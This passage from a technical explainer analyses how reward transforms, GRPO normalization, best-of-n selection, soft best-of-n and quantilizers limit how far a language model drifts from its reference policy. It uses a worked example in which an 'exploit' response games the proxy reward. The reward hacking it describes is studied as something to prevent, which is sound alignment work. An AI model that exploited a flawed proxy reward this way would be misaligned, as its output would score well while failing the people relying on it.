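The log-sigmoid leaves the penalty almost unchanged for poor responses and strengthens it for good ones. The sigmoid strengthens it for both. When a prompt's responses all score about 3 points below the reference, there is a lot of room for improvement, but the sigmoid moves the policy as little as it would if they all scored about 3 points above. Choosing the sigmoid for its two-sided cap therefore also slows learning on the prompts where the model does worst.

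### Deriving the log-sigmoid from a goal

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, arrived at the log-sigmoid by asking what alignment should produce. Their answer is a model that samples from the reference policy's responses given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each reference probability by the probability that the response is good. They add an exponent to control the strength, so the target is

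$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$, so it matches a target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)^{1/\beta}$ when $u = \log P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)$. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that preference is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the response's score minus the reference response's score, so the right reward is $\log\sigma(d)$.

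If people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the raw scores are the log-odds, 4.60 and 6.91. At $\beta = 1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{2.31}$, or about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. The effective KL coefficient for this pair is therefore about 255, the value of $\beta$ at which the raw scores would produce the same small shift. At $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical value, the raw scores would multiply the odds by 11 billion and the transformed scores by 1.09. If the reference response is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

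At the low end of the scale, the log-sigmoid barely changes the differences between raw scores. If people prefer one response to the reference 0.1% of the time and another 1% of the time, the log-sigmoid shifts the odds between them by a factor of 10 toward the second at $\beta = 1$. The raw scores give almost the same factor. The sigmoid gives a factor of 1.01 at both ends of the scale.

The derivation also gives a rule for combining several rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities, so the log-sigmoid rewards add. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each property has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other, so training on the sum of raw scores leaves their relative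 odds unchanged. Training on the sum of transformed rewards at $\beta = 1$ raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8. The other response's 99% does little to offset its 45%, because the slope of the transform is 0.01 at 99% and 0.55 at 45%.

### Why the reference score must vary by prompt

A Bradley–Terry reward model determines scores only up to an arbitrary additive constant for each prompt. After a nonlinear transform, this constant affects the effective KL penalty, so using one fixed reference score for all prompts would make the penalty on each prompt depend on an arbitrary value. Subtracting a reference score computed on the same prompt cancels the constant.

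A fixed reference also works poorly for prompts whose scores are far from it. If the reference is far above all of a prompt's scores, the log-sigmoid is nearly linear and has almost no effect, and if it is far below them, the reward saturates before the model has improved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw reward, and subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts.

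For harmlessness, they used the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of each prompt's scores. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores.

With a refusal as the reference, the penalty differs between prompts. It is about 21β where the model's usual answer already scores 3 points above a refusal, and 1.05β where it scores 3 points below. With a percentile as the reference, prompts with the same spread of scores are treated the same, and the penalty varies mainly between responses to one prompt. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the local coefficient is 1.35β for a response at the median and about 8β for one three standard deviations above the mean.

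### Matching the KL divergence

The log-sigmoid's slope is always below 1, so its effective coefficient is always above $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, the optimal policy is therefore never further from the reference than it would be with the raw reward. This is because the raw reward equals the transformed reward plus a remainder, $r - f(r)$, that also increases with $r$, and adding a second reward that ranks responses the same way never reduces the optimal policy's divergence.

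Any such transform will seem to reduce drift when $\beta$ stays fixed, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Wang and colleagues compared models at similar KL divergences, which required smaller values of $\beta$ after the transform.

| Reward | Coefficients with raw scores | Coefficients with log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.088 to 0.29 | 0.020 to 0.14 |
| Harmlessness | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.033 to 0.29 |

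The largest coefficients in the two columns differ by a factor of about 2, and the smallest by a factor of 4 to 6. This fits the formula, because stronger optimization pushes responses further above the reference, where the transform adds more to the penalty.

Lowering $\beta$ to compensate shifts the penalty from poor responses to good ones. With raw helpfulness scores and the smallest coefficient, the effective coefficient is 0.088 at every score. With the log-sigmoid at 0.020, it rises from 0.021 at $d=-3$ to 0.43 at $d=3$, matching the raw setting at $d=1.2$. The transformed reward therefore allows faster change than the raw one below that score and slower change above it.

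### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation $s$ of a prompt's rewards does nearly the opposite. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, the effective coefficient $\beta s$ is

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.5β when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1β when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty is weakest on very hard and very easy prompts. $L$ is never below $2/\beta$, twice its value without the division.

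With scores from a reward model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. In an earlier example, one prompt's responses all scored between 0.80 and 0.85, which gave $L = 0.5$ at $\beta = 0.1$. If the standard deviation of those scores is 0.0125, GRPO raises $L$ to 40. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole training set would not have this effect, because only the per-prompt version adapts the factor to each prompt, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out.

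When $\beta$ is large, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy is about half the variance of $r/\beta$. For a raw pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, that is $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the reward by its standard deviation changes this to $1/(2\beta^2)$, whatever $p$ is. The policy then drifts about equally far on every prompt. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the KL divergence is about a hundred times larger than with the raw reward.

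The coefficient shifts as training changes the success rate. Mroueh works out the consequences for rounds of training in which the reference policy stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum. If $p_0$ is the reference policy's success rate and $p_n$ is the rate after round $n$, then

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\epsilon}}\right),$$

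where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At $\beta = 1$, a prompt that starts at 10% goes to 76%, then 53%, then 45%, and stays there. A prompt that starts at 90% reaches 99.6% in one round and almost exactly 100% in the next. Without the division, the same coefficient would take them to 23% and 96%.

The success rate on the easy prompt rises to 100% because the penalty weakens as the answers become more uniform. Vojnovic and Yun describe the same feedback, in which concentrating on one answer lowers the standard deviation of the rewards and so reduces the effective weight on the penalty. The success rate can also fail to settle. With $\beta = 5$, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a starting rate of 0.1%, it goes to 35%, then 0.15%, 14% and 0.18%. When the model nearly always fails, the coefficient is tiny, so the next round moves the policy far. This raises the standard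 deviation, which restores the penalty and pulls the policy back.

Mroueh tested the recurrence by training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics at $\beta = 0.1$. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those the reference policy never solved. The rates moved toward the predicted fixed points but did not reach them, which Mroueh attributes to limited computation and sampling error. This is a loose test because at this $\beta$ the formula multiplies the odds by at least $e^{20}$, so it predicts nearly 100% for any question the reference policy solves even occasionally.

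The swapped KL penalty in standard GRPO code changes the exact values but not the overall pattern. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer ends up with probability at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, provided the reference policy gives it nonzero probability. At $\beta = 0.04$, which they cite as a widely used training library's default, this lower bound is 99.8%.

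### Small groups weaken the effect

These formulas use the exact standard deviation, but in practice GRPO estimates it from a group of perhaps 8 or 16 responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of $G$ responses of which $k$ are correct. The update points from the incorrect responses toward the correct ones, with a multiplier equal to the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. If the responses are all correct or all incorrect, the multiplier is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

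Averaging this update over random groups gives an effective coefficient of $\beta\,p(1-p)$ divided by the average group standard deviation.

| Success rate | Effective coefficient, very large groups | Effective coefficient, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50β | 0.54β |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30β | 0.43β |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10β | 0.38β |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.03β | 0.38β |

With groups of 8, the effective KL coefficient varies by less than a factor of 1.5 across all success rates. On extreme prompts it approaches $\beta/\sqrt{G-1}$ instead of zero. A hard prompt seldom produces a group with both successes and failures, so the large updates from these mixed groups are averaged with many groups that contribute no reward gradient. The runaway on easy prompts should therefore be much milder in real training than the large-group theory predicts, and larger groups should bring it back.

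Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous (all correct or all incorrect) on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates. In those groups, only the KL penalty acts, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it uses nearly the same KL coefficient for every prompt. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards the unanimous groups.

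### Choosing the coefficient for each prompt

Some methods set the coefficient prompt by prompt on purpose. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from the pass@k objective, which is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With success rate $p$ this is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. They prove that the policy that maximizes pass@k minus the KL penalty is the ordinary optimal policy with coefficient

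$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}},$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate of that optimal policy. Because $p^*$ appears on both sides, one has to solve an equation for it, but the only input from the prompt is the reference policy's success rate. The table gives the results for $k=4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, with GRPO's large-group coefficient at the start of training for comparison.

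| Reference success rate | Optimal rate, ordinary reward | Optimal rate, pass@4 | Coefficient, pass@4 | Coefficient, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 45% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 88% | 61% | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% | 128 | 0.15 |

Both methods relax the penalty on hard prompts. On easy ones, pass@4 all but freezes the policy, while GRPO's division relaxes the penalty again.

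One can use this coefficient directly in DPO, or multiply the prompt's rewards by $\beta/\beta_{\text{eff}}$ in a method that uses rewards. The multiplier has no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying it after the division. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, models trained with $k$ above 1 were usually somewhat less accurate on a single attempt than ordinarily trained models, but they did better when allowed many attempts.

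For rewards with more than two values, the corresponding objective is the expected best score among $k$ attempts. No per-prompt coefficient reproduces it, because the effective coefficient depends on the response's own reward. Inserting that varying coefficient into the training objective would give a different optimum, since the normalizing term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels between two responses only if both have the same $\beta$. The varying coefficient describes how the odds change, but to obtain those odds a developer has to transform the reward itself.

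*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) fits a transform to each prompt, replacing a response's score with the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. The slope of this transform is the density of the prompt's scores, so the KL penalty is weak where scores are common and strong where they are rare. If a prompt's scores are normal with standard deviation $s$, the local coefficient is $2.5\beta s$ at the mean and $226\beta s$ three standard deviations away. The coefficient is proportional to the spread, as in GRPO, and the transform flattens extreme scores, as the sigmoid does.

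If the scores have no ties, the quantile transform spreads the rewards of the reference policy's responses evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ and the drift are therefore the same for every prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$, each prompt's optimal policy has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, and no response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as under the reference policy. The general cap on this increase for $L = 10$ is a factor of 22,026, but a policy can come close to it only if nearly all of the reference policy's responses score at the bottom of the range, which the quantile transform prevents.

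### Choosing it for each example

Other methods adjust the coefficient for individual training examples, usually by rules of thumb. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best coefficient for DPO depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. When the pairs were close in quality, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When the rejected responses were much worse, a higher $\beta$ helped. They therefore considered

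$$\beta_i = \beta_0\,[1+\alpha\,(M_i - M_0)],$$

where $M_i$ is the reward gap that the current policy implies for pair $i$, $M_0$ is a running average of such gaps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead adjusts each pair's coefficient based on whether the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses moves steadily in one direction when $\beta$ is slightly raised or lowered. This check needs only the outputs of the current and reference policies, and the paper reports a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than from relaxing the penalty equally for all pairs. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) also argues against one fixed coefficient, because some samples offer more potential improvement and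 others more risk.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) scales each token's penalty in proportion to the size of that token's advantage, the normalized reward that drives the update. Reward and penalty grow together, so a larger advantage doesn't by itself favor a larger policy change. Removing this scaling reduced performance. The penalty limits departures from the policy that generated the samples, so it controls the size of each update rather than the total drift from a reference policy.

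Coefficients chosen pair by pair may not correspond to any reward. For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the change in log-odds between A and C must equal the change between A and B plus the change between B and C. Any transform of the reward satisfies this condition, but a separate $\beta$ for each pair might not, so if the data contain several pairs for one prompt, there may be no policy that meets all their targets. In practice, Wu and colleagues found that coefficients for individual pairs made training unstable. They instead used one coefficient per batch, computed from the batch's average gap, so the penalty on a given prompt depends partly on which other examples are in the same batch.

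## Why does best-of-n selection ignore monotone transforms of the reward?

Best-of-$n$ selection involves no training. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a transform that preserves the order, such as a sigmoid or a change of scale, has no effect. These transforms do alter the policy that KL-regularized training aims for, because they change the gaps between rewards.

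### The proof

Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the responses drawn for prompt $x$, and let $f_x$ be a strictly increasing function, which may be a different function for each prompt. For any two of the draws,

$$f_x(r(x,y_i)) > f_x(r(x,y_j)) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,y_i) > r(x,y_j).$$

The draw with the highest raw reward therefore also has the highest transformed reward. Tied responses stay tied, so the same tie-breaking rule picks the same one. This holds for every possible set of draws, and the draws come from the reference policy, which doesn't depend on the reward. So selecting with $r$ or with $f_x(r)$ returns each response with the same probability.

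The four-response example shows the contrast with the KL-regularized optimum. D is the exploit, which makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses.

| Rewards of A, B, C and D | Exploit's share, KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Exploit's share, best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 8 | 69% | 63% |
| Multiplied by 3/8 | 1.9% | 63% |
| Replaced by ranks 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.6% | 63% |

Shrinking the rewards or applying a log-sigmoid therefore doesn't protect a developer who uses best-of-$n$. But the invariance also helps the developer, because harmful monotone transforms have no effect either. Raising the size of every proxy score to the power 8 led to a collapse in quality when Zhang and colleagues trained on the result, but it wouldn't change which response best-of-$n$ selects.

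### A cap of n

Best-of-$n$ can return a response only if it is among the $n$ draws. Each draw produces $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, so the probability that $y$ appears at least once is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most $n$, whatever the reward range. This bound doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen, so it holds for any method that picks one of $n$ draws.

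If a set of responses has total probability $q$ under the reference policy, best-of-n selects a response from that set with probability at most $1-(1-q)^n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, a behavior that the reference policy shows once in a million responses can appear in at most 0.1% of selected responses. For the KL-regularized cap $e^L$ to be as low as 1,000, $L$ would have to be 6.9.

An exact formula needs the response's quantile. Let $F$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-$n$ returns $y$ when all the draws score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write this probability as

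$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = F^n - (F^-)^n.$$

The difference between $F$ and $F^-$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. When every single response is very unlikely, as with long texts, one can treat the rewards as continuous, and the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = n\,F^{\,n-1}.$$

Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of the best possible response by $n$, and this factor falls quickly for lower-ranked responses. At $n = 10$, a median response keeps only 2% of its original probability. The KL-regularized optimum guarantees every response at least $e^{-L}$ of its original probability, but best-of-$n$ has no such lower limit.

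The last column of the next table uses the same human ratings as before, which are 0 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and 0 for the exploit.

| $n$ | A | B | C | D (exploit) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.6% | 8.6% | 1.0% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 53.9% | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.10 |

The average reward rises with every increase in $n$, but the rating rises and then falls. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. With three reference models, the proxy score kept rising with $n$ while accuracy peaked and then declined. A cap of $n$ limits how common an exploit can become, but it doesn't stop selection from favoring the exploit, and the proxy score doesn't show at which $n$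 to stop.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For continuous rewards, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(nF^{n-1})$ over the returned responses. The quantile of a random response from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1, so the quantile of the returned response is the largest of $n$ uniform numbers, and the average of its logarithm is $-1/n$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

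or 1.40 nats for $n = 10$, 3.62 for $n = 100$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had long treated as exact for language models, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ returns the better one with probability $1-2^{-n}$. This approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so extra draws eventually change little, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit.

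The error depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the expression overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a long text with $\delta$ of one in a billion and $n = 100$, that is about 0.00002 nats. The error can be large for short answers, or for a model that nearly always writes the same thing. In the four-response example at $n = 1{,}000$, the expression gives 5.91 nats, but the true divergence is 5.44.

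Overstating the divergence makes best-of-$n$ look worse than it is when developers compare methods by the quality they achieve at a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned response. The estimator is close to the old expression when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/n$, and close to $-\log\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is far above it. They conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

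Mroueh extends the upper bound to rewards with ties, provided that responses with equal scores keep their reference proportions, as they do when ties are broken at random. The same method gives limits for other measures of drift. The total variation distance, for instance, is at most

$$n^{-1/(n-1)} - n^{-n/(n-1)},$$

which is 0.25 for $n = 2$ and 0.70 for $n = 10$. If people rate responses from 0 to 1, choosing the better of two draws can't change the average rating by more than 0.25, however bad the reward model is. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL divergence would only give 0.31.

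With the two policies swapped, the KL divergence is at most $n-1-\log n$, with equality for continuous rewards. At $n = 100$ that is 94 nats, against 3.6 in the usual direction. The swapped divergence is large when a policy nearly eliminates common responses, and best-of-100 does this to most of the reference policy's responses. For the KL-regularized optimum, the divergence has the same upper limit in both directions, 6.7 nats for $L = 10$, because the reference policy is the optimum for the reward $-r$ when $\pi^*$ is the starting policy.

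### Best-of-n as a KL-regularized optimum

The likelihood ratio of best-of-$n$ can be rewritten as an exponential:

$$n\,F^{\,n-1} = n\,\exp\bigl((n-1)\log F\bigr).$$

For continuous rewards, best-of-$n$ is exactly the KL-regularized optimum with the log-quantile $\log F$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is the average of $F^{n-1}$ over the reference policy, which is $1/n$. Best-of-$n$ therefore maximizes the average log-quantile minus $1/(n-1)$ times the KL divergence, so drawing more responses has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient.

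A strictly increasing transform of the reward leaves every response's quantile unchanged, so $\log F$ and the best-of-n selection stay the same too. The lower limit is missing because $\log F$ is bounded above by 0 but has no lower bound.

The log-quantile $\log F$ resembles the log-sigmoid reward, but it compares a response with a random one instead of a single chosen reference response. Both flatten near the top. Best-of-10 raises the odds of a response at the 60th percentile against one at the median by a factor of 5.2, but it raises the odds of one at the 99.9th percentile against one at the 99th by a factor of only 1.08.

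Best-of-$n$ can also be optimal for the raw reward, but only in a special case. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for distinct rewards and $n \ge 2$ the two policies coincide if and only if the reward already is a shifted and scaled log-quantile,

$$r = b + (n-1)\,\beta\,\log F.$$

The reference policy's rewards must have a maximum $b$, and their distances below it must follow an exponential distribution with mean $(n-1)\beta$, which rules out normally distributed rewards. The exact match also requires continuous rewards. For $d$ equally likely responses with this kind of reward, the divergence between the two policies is about $n/(8(n-2)d^2)$, or 0.000016 nats for $n = 10$ and $d = 100$.

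A looser match holds for very long responses. Suppose the reward is a sum over neighboring tokens, each token depends only on a limited stretch of recent text, and the KL-regularized policy may drift by $\delta$ nats per token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that with $n = e^{m\delta}$, the per-token divergence between best-of-$n$ and that policy goes to zero as the length $m$ grows. Earlier work had proved this only for independent tokens. The divergence over the whole response may still grow, and the number of draws quickly becomes impractical. A drift of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens would take about 485 million draws.

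### Where the invariance ends

Clipping never reverses the order of two responses, but it isn't strictly monotone, because it creates ties. Clipping the four rewards at 3 ties the exploit with C, the best honest answer. Together they make up 1% of the reference policy's responses, so a batch of 1,000 draws almost always contains at least one of them. If the tie is broken at random, C is selected nine times as often as the exploit because it is nine times as common. The exploit's share of selected responses falls from 63% to 10%, and drawing more responses can't raise it further. The average human rating rises from 1.10 to 2.70.

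The exploit's share now depends on the tie-breaking rule. Returning whichever tied response was drawn first also gives 10%. But if the code breaks ties by choosing the longer response, and the exploit is longer than C, the exploit is selected whenever it is drawn, and its share returns to 63%.

Rounding can also create ties. The sigmoid is strictly increasing in theory, but a computer stores its values with limited precision. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, common in machine learning, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same happens above about 17.3. Selecting on the raw score avoids these ties.

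The proof also assumes that responses are compared only with others to the same prompt. Suppose a developer instead pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top tenth as training examples. Applying one increasing transform to every prompt still doesn't change which responses are kept, but applying different transforms to different prompts can.

Another exception is when several rewards are transformed before being added. In the earlier example of helpfulness and harmlessness, a response with win rates of 90% and 90% had the same total raw score as one with 45% and 99%. If the 45% were 50%, best-of-$n$ would return the lopsided response when ranking by the raw sum, and the balanced one when ranking by the sum of log-sigmoid rewards. The order of the sums changes even though each transform preserves the order of responses on its own property. The same can happen when the scores of several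 reward models are transformed before being averaged.

Wang and colleagues tested this using best-of-$k$ selection, with $k$ from 1 to 191. They ranked responses either by the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, or by a weighted sum of the raw scores. For the raw scores, they tried nine weightings and reported the best, an equal split. Each transformed reward used the estimated median for the prompt as its reference score. A response counted as a win if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties.

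The transformed sum won clearly more often. With a single reward, the transform could not have changed the result of this test, so the gain must come from how the two rewards combine. The test also involves no training, so the gain can't come from one reward being easier to optimize than the other. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking plays little part at such small divergences, at most 4.26 nats for $k = 191$. The returned responses had more balanced scores on the two properties, as the theory predicts. But the definition of a win favors balance, since it requires a response to do well on both.

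The scale of the reward matters when the selection score includes another term. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-$n$ that adds a term for the response's log-probability under the reference model to discourage unusual text. Doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of that term and can change which response is selected.

### Soft best-of-n

Some methods, such as soft best-of-$n$, are deliberately designed without this invariance. Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes three limiting cases. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. As $\beta$ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy. With $\beta$ fixed and $n$ growing,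 it approaches the KL-regularized optimum.

Its likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}\right],$$

where the average is over the other $n-1$ draws. The ratio is largest when $y$ has the highest reward and all the others have the lowest, so

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-L}}.$$

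This is never above $n$ or $e^L$. The number of draws and the range-to-penalty ratio each impose a limit, and the smaller one dominates.

In the four-response example with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, soft best-of-$n$ returns the exploit about 48% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 3/8 lowers this to 1.8%, close to the 1.9% under the KL-regularized optimum. Bounding or shrinking the reward therefore limits the exploit in soft best-of-$n$ much as it does in training, without changing the model.

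Approaching the KL-regularized optimum can take an enormous number of draws. A method that picks one of $n$ draws can't have a KL divergence from the reference above $\log n$, because no likelihood ratio exceeds $n$. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimum is 50 nats from the reference, so matching it would take at least $e^{50}$ draws, about $5\times10^{21}$. In the same setting, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of $Z(x)$ would require about $10^{40}$ samples. With such a small $\beta$ and a realistic $n$, soft best-of-$n$ behaves almost like ordinary best-of-$n$.

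Aminian and colleagues studied how the smoothing performs when the proxy reward is wrong. For rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, they derived bounds on the KL divergence and on regret, the shortfall in true reward from the best policy. Their theory and experiments both indicate that smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. There is less reason to smooth when the proxy is very accurate, because the highest-scoring draw is then usually the best one.

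### Quantilizers

Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution to limit optimization predates its use with language models. Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer design for powerful AI agents than expected-utility maximizers. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. If the base is the reference policy, responses in the top fraction become $1/q$ times as likely and the rest get probability zero, except for any response that straddles the cutoff.

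Best-of-n selection depends only on how the scores rank the samples, so applying a strictly increasing transform to the final score doesn't change which sample is selected. If the score is an average over uncertain outcomes, transforming the utility of each outcome before averaging can change the ranking. Transforming individual rewards before summing them can change it too.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the main guarantee. The expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution when $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times when $q = 0.01$. The proof needs only the cap on the likelihood ratio and a cost that is never negative, and the cost can be unknown. The same guarantee therefore holds for best-of-$n$ with a factor of $n$, and for the KL-regularized optimum with a factor of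 $e^L$.

Among all policies whose likelihood ratios are at most $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest average reward. It gives the maximum ratio to the best response, then the next best, and so on until it has assigned all the probability. Best-of-$n$ with $n = 1/q$ has the same cap but reaches it only for the best response. At a cap of 100, the quantilizer's KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, which is about one nat more than that of best-of-100.

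In the four-response example, a quantilizer returns the exploit 1% of the time at $q = 0.1$, 10% at $q = 0.01$, and 100% at $q = 0.001$. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, objects to quantilizers because lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. The paper also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost.

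Repeated choices weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten independent choices with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. Best-of-$n$ has the same problem when it selects each block of text separately. With four blocks and ten candidates for each, a particular text can become up to 10,000 times as likely.

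*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. Carey writes true performance as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, the proxy never underrates performance. In that case, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure maximization has the best guarantee. With no limit on either side, only imitation has any guarantee.

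Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards, training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the flawed reward in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball, which had just 380 demonstrations, so a $q$ of 0.01 leaves about four to learn from.

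### Training a model for best-of-n

KL-regularized training has the same invariance if it uses each response's quantile as the reward, as Matrenok and colleagues do. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the calibrated reward, counting a tie as half a win, and proves that no strictly increasing transform of the raw reward changes it. Training on the quantile maximizes the chance of beating a response from the reference policy, minus the KL penalty. Using the quantile's logarithm as the reward instead gives the objective for best-of-$n$ distillation, which trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-$n$ selects from many.

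The quantile has to be estimated. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses from the reference policy for each training prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. A sample of 100 can't reliably distinguish the 99th percentile from the 99.9th, and best-of-1,000 depends on distinctions like that.

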